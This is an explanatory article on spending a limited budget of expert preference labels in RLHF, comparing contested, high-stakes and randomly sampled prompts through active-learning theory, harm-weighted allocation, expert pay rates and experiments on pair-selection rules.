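# How to Spend a Limited Budget of Expert Feedback: Contested Prompts, High-Stakes Prompts or Broad Coverage

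## The annotation budget and the three ways to spend it

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Comparing answers takes time, and medical or legal questions require doctors or lawyers who could be seeing patients or clients instead.

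Suppose a team has 100,000 prompts (a prompt is the request or conversation to which a model responds) and can afford 1,000 judgements from expert annotators, people with a scarce and relevant skill. The experts can judge at most one prompt in a hundred. The team could give them prompts on which competent people disagree, the few prompts where a bad answer could hurt someone, or a random sample. An AI system could judge the rest cheaply, or the team could leave them unjudged.

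### From one judgement to a trained model

In the standard procedure, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in statistical terms in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator compares a response pair, which is two candidate answers to the same prompt. The annotator's judgment that one answer is better, or that they tie, is a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because people can pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. The label is only relative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that even when both answers are wrong, the model can still learn from a label on which is less wrong.

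A label covers one pair, and the developer wants a score for any answer to any prompt. So the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer now produces a single number, to give the preferred answers higher scores. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

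Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference between the scores, called the reward gap, is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change A's chance, because the formula uses only the gap.

During training, each label pushes on the gap with a force equal to one minus the probability the reward model gave to that outcome. If the annotator picks A, as expected, the label pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27. If the annotator picks B, it pushes the other way with a force of 0.73, nearly three times as strong. That force is the same whether the annotator picked B because the reward model was wrong or because the annotator was tired.

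The policy, the language model that the team wants to improve, then writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them in place of the annotators, so no person needs to read them. An algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version. Liu and colleagues warn that if the reward model is flawed, the policy may exploit the flaws without getting any better.

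Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Instead, an answer's score rises with the logarithm of how much more likely the policy now is to give that answer than the starting model was. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, then (with the scaling constant set to 1) A's score is about 1.39 higher than B's, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the policy until these implied chances fit the labels. Under either method, 1,000 labels directly constrain score differences only on the labelled pairs, and all other differences depend on how the model generalizes.

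### The case for each option

A contested prompt is one where competent annotators disagree about the answers, even after careful reading. The argument for spending on these prompts is that the team could get the same verdict on an obvious case for a fraction of what an expert charges. *RLTHF* (2025), a proposal for dividing labelling between AI and people, makes a version of this argument when it claims that the examples that challenge an AI judge are often the most critical for adapting a model to a specialized task. But this claim is about examples that are hard for the AI, so it supports spending on contested prompts only to the extent that people also disagree about those examples.

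High-stakes prompts are usually rare, so a random sample is likely to miss them. If ten of the team's 100,000 prompts could lead to a serious injury, a random draw of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If it includes none, the reward model has to score answers to those ten by generalizing from other prompts. If the team searches for the high-stakes prompts instead, it can give each one several expert labels and still have most of its budget left.

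Coverage is how much of the range of prompts and answers in actual use is represented in the labelled data. The policy will have to handle that whole range, and a random sample of 1,000 gives about ten labels to any subject that makes up 1% of the traffic. A random sample also lets the team estimate how often its reward model errs in ordinary use, which a hand-picked set cannot do unless the team corrects for how it was chosen. Perhaps the strongest attraction of random sampling is that the team does not have to predict where the problems are, since it may well be wrong about that.

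### Three things people call "hard"

"Give the experts the hard ones" is an ambiguous policy because people use "hard" for at least three situations. The three response pairs below illustrate them, all for the same prompt: "My father has weeks to live and hasn't asked about it. My brothers want me to keep it from him. What should I do?"

In one pair of answers, the first advises telling the father and the second advises waiting until he asks. Palliative-care doctors could read both carefully and split evenly. A reward model trained on plenty of labels for similar cases would correctly predict a 50/50 split, and another thousand labels wouldn't change that prediction. This is irreducible, or aleatoric, variation, meaning the spread in human labels that remains however many the team collects.

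In another pair, both answers advise telling him, in slightly different words. No doctor cares much which one wins, so if the form has no box for a tie, the doctors will pick more or less at random. The reward gap is small because the answers are about equally good.

In the last pair, both answers again advise telling him, but one adds that if he becomes agitated, the son can give him a second fentanyl patch. A second patch could stop his breathing, and any palliative-care doctor would reject that advice at once. Yet a reward model trained on few labels about opioid patches may score the two answers almost alike. This uncertainty is reducible (epistemic), which means more labels would remove it, and here a handful might be enough.

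The reward model can give all three pairs a predicted chance near 50%, so the team cannot tell from the prediction alone which situation it is in. Stakes are separate from all three kinds of hardness. The last pair is the only dangerous one, and it is also the easiest for a doctor to judge.

When doctors disagree over whether to tell the father, half may strongly favour one answer and half the other. Each doctor then sees a wide gap between the answers, but a reward model fitted to the pooled labels gives both about the same score, just as it would if every doctor were indifferent. As Liu and colleagues explain, the basic formula assumes that all annotators share one preference, whereas real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Somebody has to decide whether the scores should represent the average person, a particular group or each individual user, because collecting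 more labels will not settle it.

### Choosing prompts, choosing pairs, choosing people

The three pairs all belong to one prompt, so selecting prompts and selecting response pairs are different decisions. The pair determines which distinction the annotator can draw within the prompt's subject. If the policy generates four answers to each prompt, there are six possible pairs per prompt and 600,000 across the team's collection. A team that has chosen its prompts well can still waste its budget on pairs of near-identical answers. Lambert gives an example from an early version of ChatGPT, which offered him two responses so close in content that his choice could have given the company very little information.

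A good set of prompts also stays useful for as long as people ask such things, whereas pairs of answers become less useful as the model in training changes, because labels work best on answers from that model or a close relative of it. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that the best way to pick pairs depends on the budget. With a virtually unlimited budget, Borda–Copeland gave better overall rankings than random pairing. With a tight budget, Swiss InfoGain, which aims to get the most information out of each comparison, had the advantage. These results don't show which prompts to label.

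Annotators differ in reliability, so it also matters whom to ask. Some statistical models assign each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. With a gap of 1, an expert whose number is 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and an annotator whose number is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A majority vote of five people at 62% is right about 72% of the time if their errors are independent, so under these assumptions one expert is more accurate than the five. The expert keeps this advantage only on subjects they know well. Liu and colleagues note that many of these models hold reliability constant across subjects, though the same person may be very reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

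### What the money buys

The budget is a product of three numbers:

budget = number of prompts × labels per prompt × cost per label

A thousand labels can cover 1,000 prompts once or 200 prompts five times. A team that wants broad coverage will lean towards many prompts with one label each. A team interested in contested prompts needs more than one label per prompt, since a single label can't reveal a disagreement, and it will spend part of the budget finding out which prompts are contested. High-stakes prompts tend to raise the price per label, because the people qualified to judge them charge more.

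Collecting several labels per prompt can mean having several people judge one pair of answers or one person judge several pairs. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, had several annotators judge the same two answers. Each annotator gave a preference, marked whether either answer leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and wrote down the reasons. Labels like these take longer than a click, so they cost more when experts provide them.

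Simple comparisons can be very cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a mix of human and AI labels, put the price of its human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each label taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs $1 to more than $10, while one from an AI labeller (a language model that gives preference labels in place of a person) costs less than a cent. At that price, an AI labeller could judge the team's other 99,000 prompts for under $1,000.

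That price helps explain why AI feedback became the default for much of this work. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but introduce biases into the data. Academic experiments have generally found that AI preference data performs about as well as human data, and later work favours a mix that sends the difficult items to people. The leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This is weaker evidence for expert labels than it looks, because Lambert suggests that the advantage may come from the companies' prompts or from signals from their users. Outsiders also do not know the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models.

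Companies still pay experts for several kinds of work. Lawyers, doctors and PhD holders grade model answers on contract, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Others write scoring guides, or rubrics, work that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing a bar exam. Experts also write new prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do. Lambert expects people to remain essential for that work and for establishing correct answers in the first place.

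An AI judge can apply a rubric to any number of answers, which stretches the budget in a way the formula above leaves out. Ordinary annotations can also be reused to some extent. In one of the two scoring methods in *PrivacyAlign*, an AI judge sees the human annotations for a prompt whenever it scores a new answer to that prompt, so a few people's comments guide many scores.

Rates for this work vary widely. Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (2026) reported in January that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, states an average of $86 an hour. That average covers much more than preference labeling, including video transcription. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, some of whom work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. It paid contractors about $2 million a day then and more than $4 million a day by August, according to The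 Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of advertised rates up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists. *The AI Training Rate Card* (December 2026), compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists median advertised rates that range across platforms from $20 to $141 for law and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing. Both sources give offered rates, and nobody has published a comparable series of what experts received.

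If a careful comparison takes five minutes, the team's 1,000 labels cost about $7,200 at Mercor's average rate and about $33,000 at the attorney's rate, before the recruiter's margin. The team won't use some of these labels. Lambert describes a smaller commercial contract, at around $500,000, as weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while both sides work out what the instructions mean. If the team discards a fifth of its labels, each usable one costs a quarter more.

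## What theory says about the most useful label

Expert labels are expensive, so it helps to know how informative a label will be before paying for it. Statisticians who design experiments measure this with Fisher information, the precision that one observation adds to an estimate of an unknown number. Research on active selection, where an algorithm chooses which items to label next, uses Fisher information and several rival measures. These measures differ on close calls, mostly because they serve different goals.

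### The information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying one feature, such as how much of the question the answer covers, by a weight w. If two answers differ by x on that feature, their reward gap is wx, and under the Bradley–Terry model the first answer wins with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−wx). Liu and colleagues point out that fitting such a model is logistic regression on feature differences.

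Each label pushes the estimate of w up or down. The push is (1 − p)x if the annotator picks the first answer and −px if the annotator picks the other one. At the true weight these pushes average out to zero. The average squared push is

p(1 − p)²x² + (1 − p)p²x² = p(1 − p)x²

and that is the Fisher information in one comparison. Information from separate labels adds up. With many labels, the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

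The x² part grows as the answers become more different. The p(1 − p) part is largest when the outcome is a toss-up and shrinks as the outcome becomes predictable. With a weight of 1, the two combine like this:

| Feature difference | Chance that the better answer wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 509 |
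| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 354 |

A pair with a moderate gap is more useful to label than a near-tie or an obvious win. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the obvious win to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. The near-tie is useless here because its two answers are the same on the only feature that counts, so the choice between them cannot depend on w. A team that always labelled the pairs with predictions closest to 50% would label these near-ties first.

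The best feature difference depends on the weight, which the team doesn't know yet. If the true weight is 2, a difference of 2.4 produces a reward gap of 4.8, and the information drops from 0.44 to about 0.05. So the team uses its current estimate of the weight to choose some labels, collects them, and updates the estimate before choosing more.

### Several features and D-optimal design

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and some of the differences cancel. Suppose the reward model has two features, accuracy and warmth, each with a true weight of 1, and one answer is ahead by 2 on accuracy and behind by 2 on warmth. The two answers get the same score, but comparing them is very informative because the annotators' choices show which feature they value more.

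With several features, x is a list of differences and the information in a label is a matrix, p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where xxᵀ is the table of all products of the entries in x. For the pair above, the information matrix has 1s on its diagonal and −1s elsewhere. Two labels on pairs like this give a matrix with 2s and −2s, whose determinant is 2 × 2 − (−2) × (−2) = 0. The team would learn how the two weights compare but nothing about their sum. If it uses one of the two labels on a pair where one answer leads by 1.2 on both features, the determinant rises to 0.44.

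D-optimal design applies this idea to a whole batch. Among all the sets C of pairs that the team can afford, it picks the one that maximizes

det( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ ), summing over the pairs i in C

The determinant is large only if the labels carry information in every direction. The plausible values of the weights fill an ellipsoid, and the D-optimal set of labels makes its volume as small as possible. Maximizing the determinant therefore favors a varied batch with uncertain outcomes. The calculation can also include the labels that the team already has, to avoid collecting the same information twice.

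The last layer of a neural network is a weighted sum of features, though the network as a whole isn't. Shen and colleagues treat that layer's inputs as the features and apply the classical formula to them, which did well in their tests on language models. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of these inputs for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. A thousand comparisons give information about at most 1,000 directions, so the determinant for 4,096 weights would be zero whichever pairs the team chose. The usual fix is to add a term for prior beliefs about the weights. This keeps the determinant above zero, but the estimates in most directions then depend on those beliefs.

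D-optimal design does not account for traffic or harm, so a feature direction that matters in one conversation in a million counts as much as one that matters in every conversation. A related criterion, G-optimality, minimizes the variance of the least certain prediction on a set of answers that the team specifies, which could include answers to its high-stakes prompts. Both criteria depend on features that capture the relevant difference. If a reward model's features barely change when an answer adds a second fentanyl patch, neither criterion favors asking experts to compare the two versions.

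### Ranking every pair correctly

D-optimal design is meant to estimate the weights precisely. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the collection, with high probability. For that purpose, the size of a reward gap doesn't matter once its sign is clear.

Zhao and Jun's simple greedy rule subtracts the size of each pair's estimated gap from its margin of error and labels the pair with the highest result. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of error of 2, and another has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. The results are −1 and 0.3, so the rule labels the second pair, whose interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and leaves the winner uncertain. A method that uses only margins of error would label the first pair, even though its interval runs from 1 to 5 and the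 winner is already known. Zhao and Jun's full experimental design spreads the labels to minimize the largest ratio, over all pairs, of margin of error to true gap.

The number of labels needed therefore depends on the problem at hand, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. In Zhao and Jun's example, d pairs share no features, and every gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. A G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it measures every pair as precisely as the close one requires. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, the G-optimal method needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound, which shows that the main term for their full design is close to the best possible as long as no reward gap is very large.

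That full design requires a lot of labeling for a small team. Its guarantee doesn't cover labels chosen based on earlier ones, so the algorithm collects the entire set again at the end. The greedy rule skips this second round, but its advantage has been proven only for the example above.

The result's support for labeling close calls depends largely on the goal. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with 1/ε², so halving the gap ε quadruples it. Ji, He and Gu find the same growth in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* for a method that trains the policy directly. Zhao and Jun have to assume that no pair is exactly tied, because no number of labels could settle a tie. But picking the worse of two nearly equal answers does almost no harm, and earlier work barely counted such mistakes because it measured success by how much worse the chosen answer was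 than the best one available. Zhao and Jun object that this measure ignores the order of all the answers below the top. Their objection is fair if the policy learns from the whole ranking, but they leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

### Doubt that more labels can remove

A reward model can predict 50% both for the palliative-care pair that the doctors disagree about and for the pair with the dangerous second patch. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that distinguishes the two cases, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

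BALD starts from a range of reward models that all fit the existing labels reasonably well. It then measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The value of a label y is the mutual information between the label and the unknown weights w:

I(y; w) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each model's prediction]

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty about the label. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the irreducible variation, and subtracting it leaves the reducible uncertainty. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) used the method to decide which galaxies people should classify, and describes its target as "confident disagreement between possible models".

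For the patch, suppose half the plausible models give the dangerous answer a 95% chance of winning and half give it 5%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction is fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. The label is worth the difference, 0.71 bits, and a doctor's verdict would rule out about half of the models. For the question of whether to tell the father, every plausible model predicts 50%. The total uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual models are both 1 bit, so the label is worth nothing. The same is true for two answers that give identical advice in slightly different words.

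A contested prompt can have the highest possible label entropy and still teach a single-score reward model very little. Detecting even a modest majority, such as a 60–40 split, at two standard errors takes about 100 labels on a single pair, or a tenth of the team's budget.

This holds only after the model has learned that opinion is divided. If some plausible models predict that doctors strongly favour openness and others that they favour waiting, the first labels will be useful, and may also help with other prompts that involve the same trade-off. It also holds only for a model that uses the same score for every annotator. If nearly all hospice nurses preferred one answer and nearly all surgeons the other, a model that took the annotator's profession into account could learn a lot from labels that look random when pooled.

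Houlsby and colleagues tested what happens when a method ignores the distinction. They built an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Maximum-entropy selection did poorly because it kept requesting labels in the noisy block, and so did a method that lets a committee of models vote but ignores each model's confidence. BALD avoided the block. On many of the real datasets, maximum entropy did as well as BALD, which they take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Preference labels on contested prompts are noisy by definition, so they resemble the artificial case more closely.

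BALD assigns almost no value to a pair if every plausible model confidently gives the dangerous answer a high score, because the models don't disagree. The team would need another way to find that pair, such as a random sample or a deliberate search.

### Why noisy labels shrink the gains

Active selection's reputation comes from problems without noise. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of course notes, describes the standard example, in which points on a line belong to one class below an unknown threshold and another above it. An algorithm that repeatedly requests a label for the midpoint of the remaining interval finds the threshold in about 6 labels, while random sampling needs close to 100 to match it. After n labels, the error is around 2^−n with active selection and 1/n with random sampling.

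In a preference problem, the threshold is the point where two answers have equal scores, and under the Bradley–Terry model the labels near that point are almost coin flips. The algorithm therefore goes straight to the place where each label is least reliable. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, work out how much this costs. They use a version of the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits how slowly the labels become reliable as one moves away from the threshold θ:

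|P(label is 1 at x) − 1/2| ≥ c |x − θ|^(κ − 1)

If κ is 1, the probability jumps at the threshold and every label's chance of being right exceeds 50% by at least c. Active selection then keeps its exponential advantage, though noise slows learning. Castro and Nowak's bound implies that labels that are right 60% of the time need about 20 times as many repetitions as labels that are right 95% of the time.

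If κ is 2, the probability passes smoothly through 50%, as it does under Bradley–Terry. The avoidable error then falls as n^−1 with active selection and n^−2/3 with random sampling. Ignoring constants, random sampling leaves ten times as much avoidable error after 1,000 labels. As κ grows, the curve gets flatter around the threshold and the advantage of active selection shrinks. At κ = 5, random sampling leaves only about 1.6 times as much avoidable error after 1,000 labels.

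The threshold on a line is also the easiest case. With more features, the boundary becomes a surface, and the team needs labels all over it. For a rough boundary in 11 dimensions with κ = 2, Castro and Nowak's formulas give an advantage of only about 9% with 1,000 labels. A reward model built on a good language model should do better, because the language model has already organized the features, but the tenfold figure still depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

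The worst case for active selection resembles a large supply of contested prompts. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) examines a looser condition under which several decision rules can tie for best, as they do when labels are split exactly 50–50 across a whole region. Under that condition, no active method improves on random sampling if the inputs are spread nearly evenly.

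A newer theorem is more encouraging. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke compares a learner with the best rule in a fixed class and proves that active selection always reduces the main term in the number of labels needed. The two results concern different settings, so they don't contradict each other. The savings again depend on noise. The main term shrinks to a fraction proportional to the best rule's error rate, so the team saves a lot when that rule is nearly always right and much less when it is often wrong.

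Another option is to let the learner decline to answer. Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) shows that a learner that can abstain, with a controlled penalty for abstaining, regains the exponential savings without assuming low noise. It can stop asking about a point once it has established that the label is close to a coin flip. For a reward model, abstaining could mean recording a tie between the two answers about telling the father and using the remaining labels on other prompts. Whether a tie is acceptable depends on what the policy does with it.

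### Dividing labels by traffic, harm and variability

None of these measures takes account of the fact that a mistake about opioids is worse than a mistake about tone. Survey statisticians have a simple rule that can. Suppose the team sorts its prompts into groups and wants to estimate the reward model's average loss, where a loss occurs whenever an expert's label disagrees with the reward model's favourite answer. The variance of the estimate is the sum, over the groups, of

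(traffic share × harm weight × label standard deviation)² / number of labels

For a fixed total number of labels, this sum is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to its traffic share × harm weight × label standard deviation. Without the harm weight, this rule is called Neyman allocation. The standard deviations below correspond to disagreement rates of 10% on routine prompts, 50% on contested ones and 20% on high-stakes ones.

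| Prompts | Traffic share | Harm weight | Standard deviation | Labels out of 1,000 | Labels with all harm weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 1 | 0.3 | 378 | 846 |
| Contested | 0.09 | 1 | 0.5 | 63 | 141 |
| High-stakes | 0.01 | 100 | 0.4 | 559 | 13 |

The high-stakes prompts make up 1% of the traffic and get more than half of the labels. The true harm-weighted loss in this example is 0.335, and with this allocation the standard error of the estimate is about 0.02. If the team divided its labels in proportion to traffic, the high-stakes group would get only 10 and the standard error would be about 0.13. The team would then need more than 30,000 labels to reduce it to about 0.02. To favor high-stakes prompts, the team has to know which ones they are, and finding them takes additional work.

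The allocation depends mostly on the harm weight. High-stakes prompts get 559 labels at a weight of 100, about 113 at 10, and 13 at 1. The weight is a value judgement, because data can't show that a dangerous answer about opioids is 100 times as bad as a clumsy email. A team that leaves the weight out is in effect setting it to 1.

The rule is optimal for estimating average loss, but not necessarily for training a reward model. Labels on contested prompts vary a lot, so an estimate needs more of them, but much of that variation is irreducible, and buying more labels won't improve the reward model. On the high-stakes prompts, the model might learn most of what it needs from a few labels about patches, and the next few hundred could add almost nothing to training while still making the estimate more precise. The rule also treats the groups as separate, although a reward model may learn something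 about medical danger from routine medical questions.

A learning version would choose the label expected to reduce future harm-weighted loss the most. Houlsby and colleagues call methods of this kind decision-theoretic. These methods require knowing in advance which cases will come up in use, and they must update the model for every candidate pair and every possible label. For the team's 600,000 possible pairs, choosing a single label takes 1.2 million updates. BALD needs much less computation because it ignores losses, but this is also its weakness when a few prompts account for most of the harm.

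### Small budgets and large budgets

All these methods depend on a model that is already somewhat informative. BALD compares plausible models, and D-optimal design needs estimated win probabilities. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that BALD sometimes selected poor points at the very start, and suggested picking the first few at random.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that the problem goes deeper, and that small and large budgets call for opposite strategies. Their model divides the data into an easy region and a hard one, which the learner masters independently. In their worked example, the easy region holds 80% of the data and its error falls as e^−m, where m is the number of labels spent there. Labels in the hard region are only a tenth as effective. Starting from a random sample of size m, moving a label to the easy region reduces the total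 error if

e^(−0.8m) / e^(−0.02m) > 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.025

This is true as long as m is below about 4.7. Early on, each label in the easy region greatly reduces the error on most of the data. Once the easy region is nearly solved, more labels there reduce the error very little, so labels in the hard region help more, even though progress there is slow. The value 4.7 is specific to this example. If learning were 100 times slower, the switch would come at about 470 labels.

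Hacohen and colleagues tested the idea on image classification with TypiClust, which groups unlabelled images by similarity and asks for a label on the most typical image in each group. With 1 to 10 labels per class in each round, it clearly beat random selection, while the usual uncertainty-based methods did no better than random. Both parts mattered, since choosing typical images without grouping gave images that were too alike, and choosing random images from each group lost much of the gain. With large budgets, the ranking reversed.

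Choosing the examples a model is most uncertain about works poorly when there are few labels, and unreliable uncertainty estimates are probably not the only reason. Hacohen and colleagues trained a separate network on all the labels of a standard image dataset and used its much better uncertainty estimates to choose examples for a new network. At small budgets, the most uncertain examples were still a poor choice, and did even worse than those picked with ordinary, unreliable estimates.

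The follow-up *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) addresses how to tell which regime a project is in. It tests simple small-budget and large-budget strategies against random selection and uses the results to choose between the two types. Swapping in other strategies of each type did not change its decisions. The switch may not always go in the same direction, however. Castro and Nowak complained that many methods of an earlier generation did very well with a few labels, then fell behind random sampling as labels accumulated.

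It isn't obvious whether 1,000 expert labels count as a low or a high budget. The number is small compared with the thousands of features in a reward model, and Hacohen and colleagues note that in complex problems a "low" budget may still contain many examples. But a reward model built on a language model starts with far more knowledge than an image classifier trained from scratch, so it may already handle the easy cases well. If cheap AI labels cover the ordinary prompts first, the experts' labels come later, when harder cases should be more useful.

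The advice to start with typical examples also assumes that all errors do equal harm. If errors in the hard region of the worked example do k times as much harm, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes 0.025k. When k is 10, the switch to hard examples comes at about 1.8 labels instead of 4.7. When k is 40 or more, the left-hand side can never exceed the right, so extra labels should go to the hard region from the start.

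## Experiments that let an algorithm choose what to label

Since 2024, several research groups have tried selection rules like these on language models, with conflicting results. In some experiments, a good rule matches random selection with a sixth as many labels or fewer. In others, random selection does better. Nearly all the experiments use an AI labeller or a reward model where a real project would use people. This makes them affordable but limits what they can show about contested prompts.

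### The selection loop

Most of the experiments follow the same loop. One or more language models write several answers to each prompt in a batch. A reward model estimates a score for each answer, with a margin of uncertainty. A selection rule picks pairs of answers, and an annotator labels them. The developer then retrains the reward model on all the labels so far, which makes its estimates slightly better for the next batch.

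The margin of uncertainty often comes from an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different starting points. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that needs little computation. One language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and 20 small networks each compute a score from that list. The average of the 20 scores is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The scores tend to be similar for answers that resemble labelled ones and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Training also pulls each network towards its own random starting point, strongly at first and then more weakly, so that the networks don't all converge on the same solution.

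The spread is meant to capture reducible uncertainty, so it can be small even when doctors disagree about which answer is better.

Melikidze and colleagues used this loop to compare nine selection rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt, which gave 435 possible pairs of answers per prompt. After a rule picked a pair, an AI labeller rated both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

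### Nine ways to pick a pair

Four of the rules do not use the ensemble. Random picks two answers at random. The UltraFeedback rule draws four answers, has the labeller rate them all, and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the labeller rate all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst, which would be far too expensive with human experts. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the larger model's answer as better, so it needs no labels.

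The other five rules use the estimated scores and margins. Suppose the ensemble gives these estimates for four answers:

| Answer | Estimated score | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.4 | −2.4 to −1.6 |

InfoMax picks the pair for which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Here that is B and C, because the estimates of B's chance of winning range from 38% to 96%.

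Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then redraws until a different answer scores highest, and picks that one too. It usually picks A and B. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival and pairs it with its most threatening rival, so it also picks A and B. Both rules come from research on dueling bandits, which aims to find the best option through pairwise comparisons.

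Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that favor pairs with a large gap in score. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) also draws random scores, but it pairs a likely best answer with a likely worst one, usually A and D. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's, which is again A and D. If C's margin were 2 instead of 1.5, DeltaUCB would pick C and D, because the top of C's range would then be higher than the top of A's.

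### Large gaps train better policies

Melikidze and colleagues compared the rules by training copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, one on each rule's pairs. They averaged the results over four benchmarks covering mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a reward model on each set of pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. Before this training, the model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, both out of 1. The average gap below is the mean difference between the labeller's ratings of the winning and losing answers.

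| Rule | Answers rated per prompt | Average gap | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
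| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The four rules with an average gap above 1.6 each improved the policy by at least 0.111, and no other rule improved it by more than 0.046. DTS found excellent answers, as it was designed to do, but paired them with other excellent answers. Its losing answers had an average rating of 4.58, slightly higher than the 4.52 of random selection's winning answers, so the policy spent much of its training learning to avoid good answers. With InfoMax, the ensemble was confident about the large, recent models because they nearly always did well, so the rule kept choosing small, erratic ones, and even its winning answers had an average rating of only 3.67.

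The large-gap rules also needed far fewer labels. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than one trained on 60,000 pairs chosen by random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the dueling-bandit rules. About half of DRTS's average gain comes from the chat benchmark, where another AI model judges the answers. Without that benchmark, DRTS has a smaller advantage over random selection, with a gain of 0.083 compared with 0.036.

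The evidence that large gaps improve reward models is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward models gained an average of 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the table. The policy gains fell to 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice those from random selection. Tuning may explain part of the drop, because they had chosen the settings for each ensemble-based rule by its results on these same benchmarks, and random selection has no such settings.

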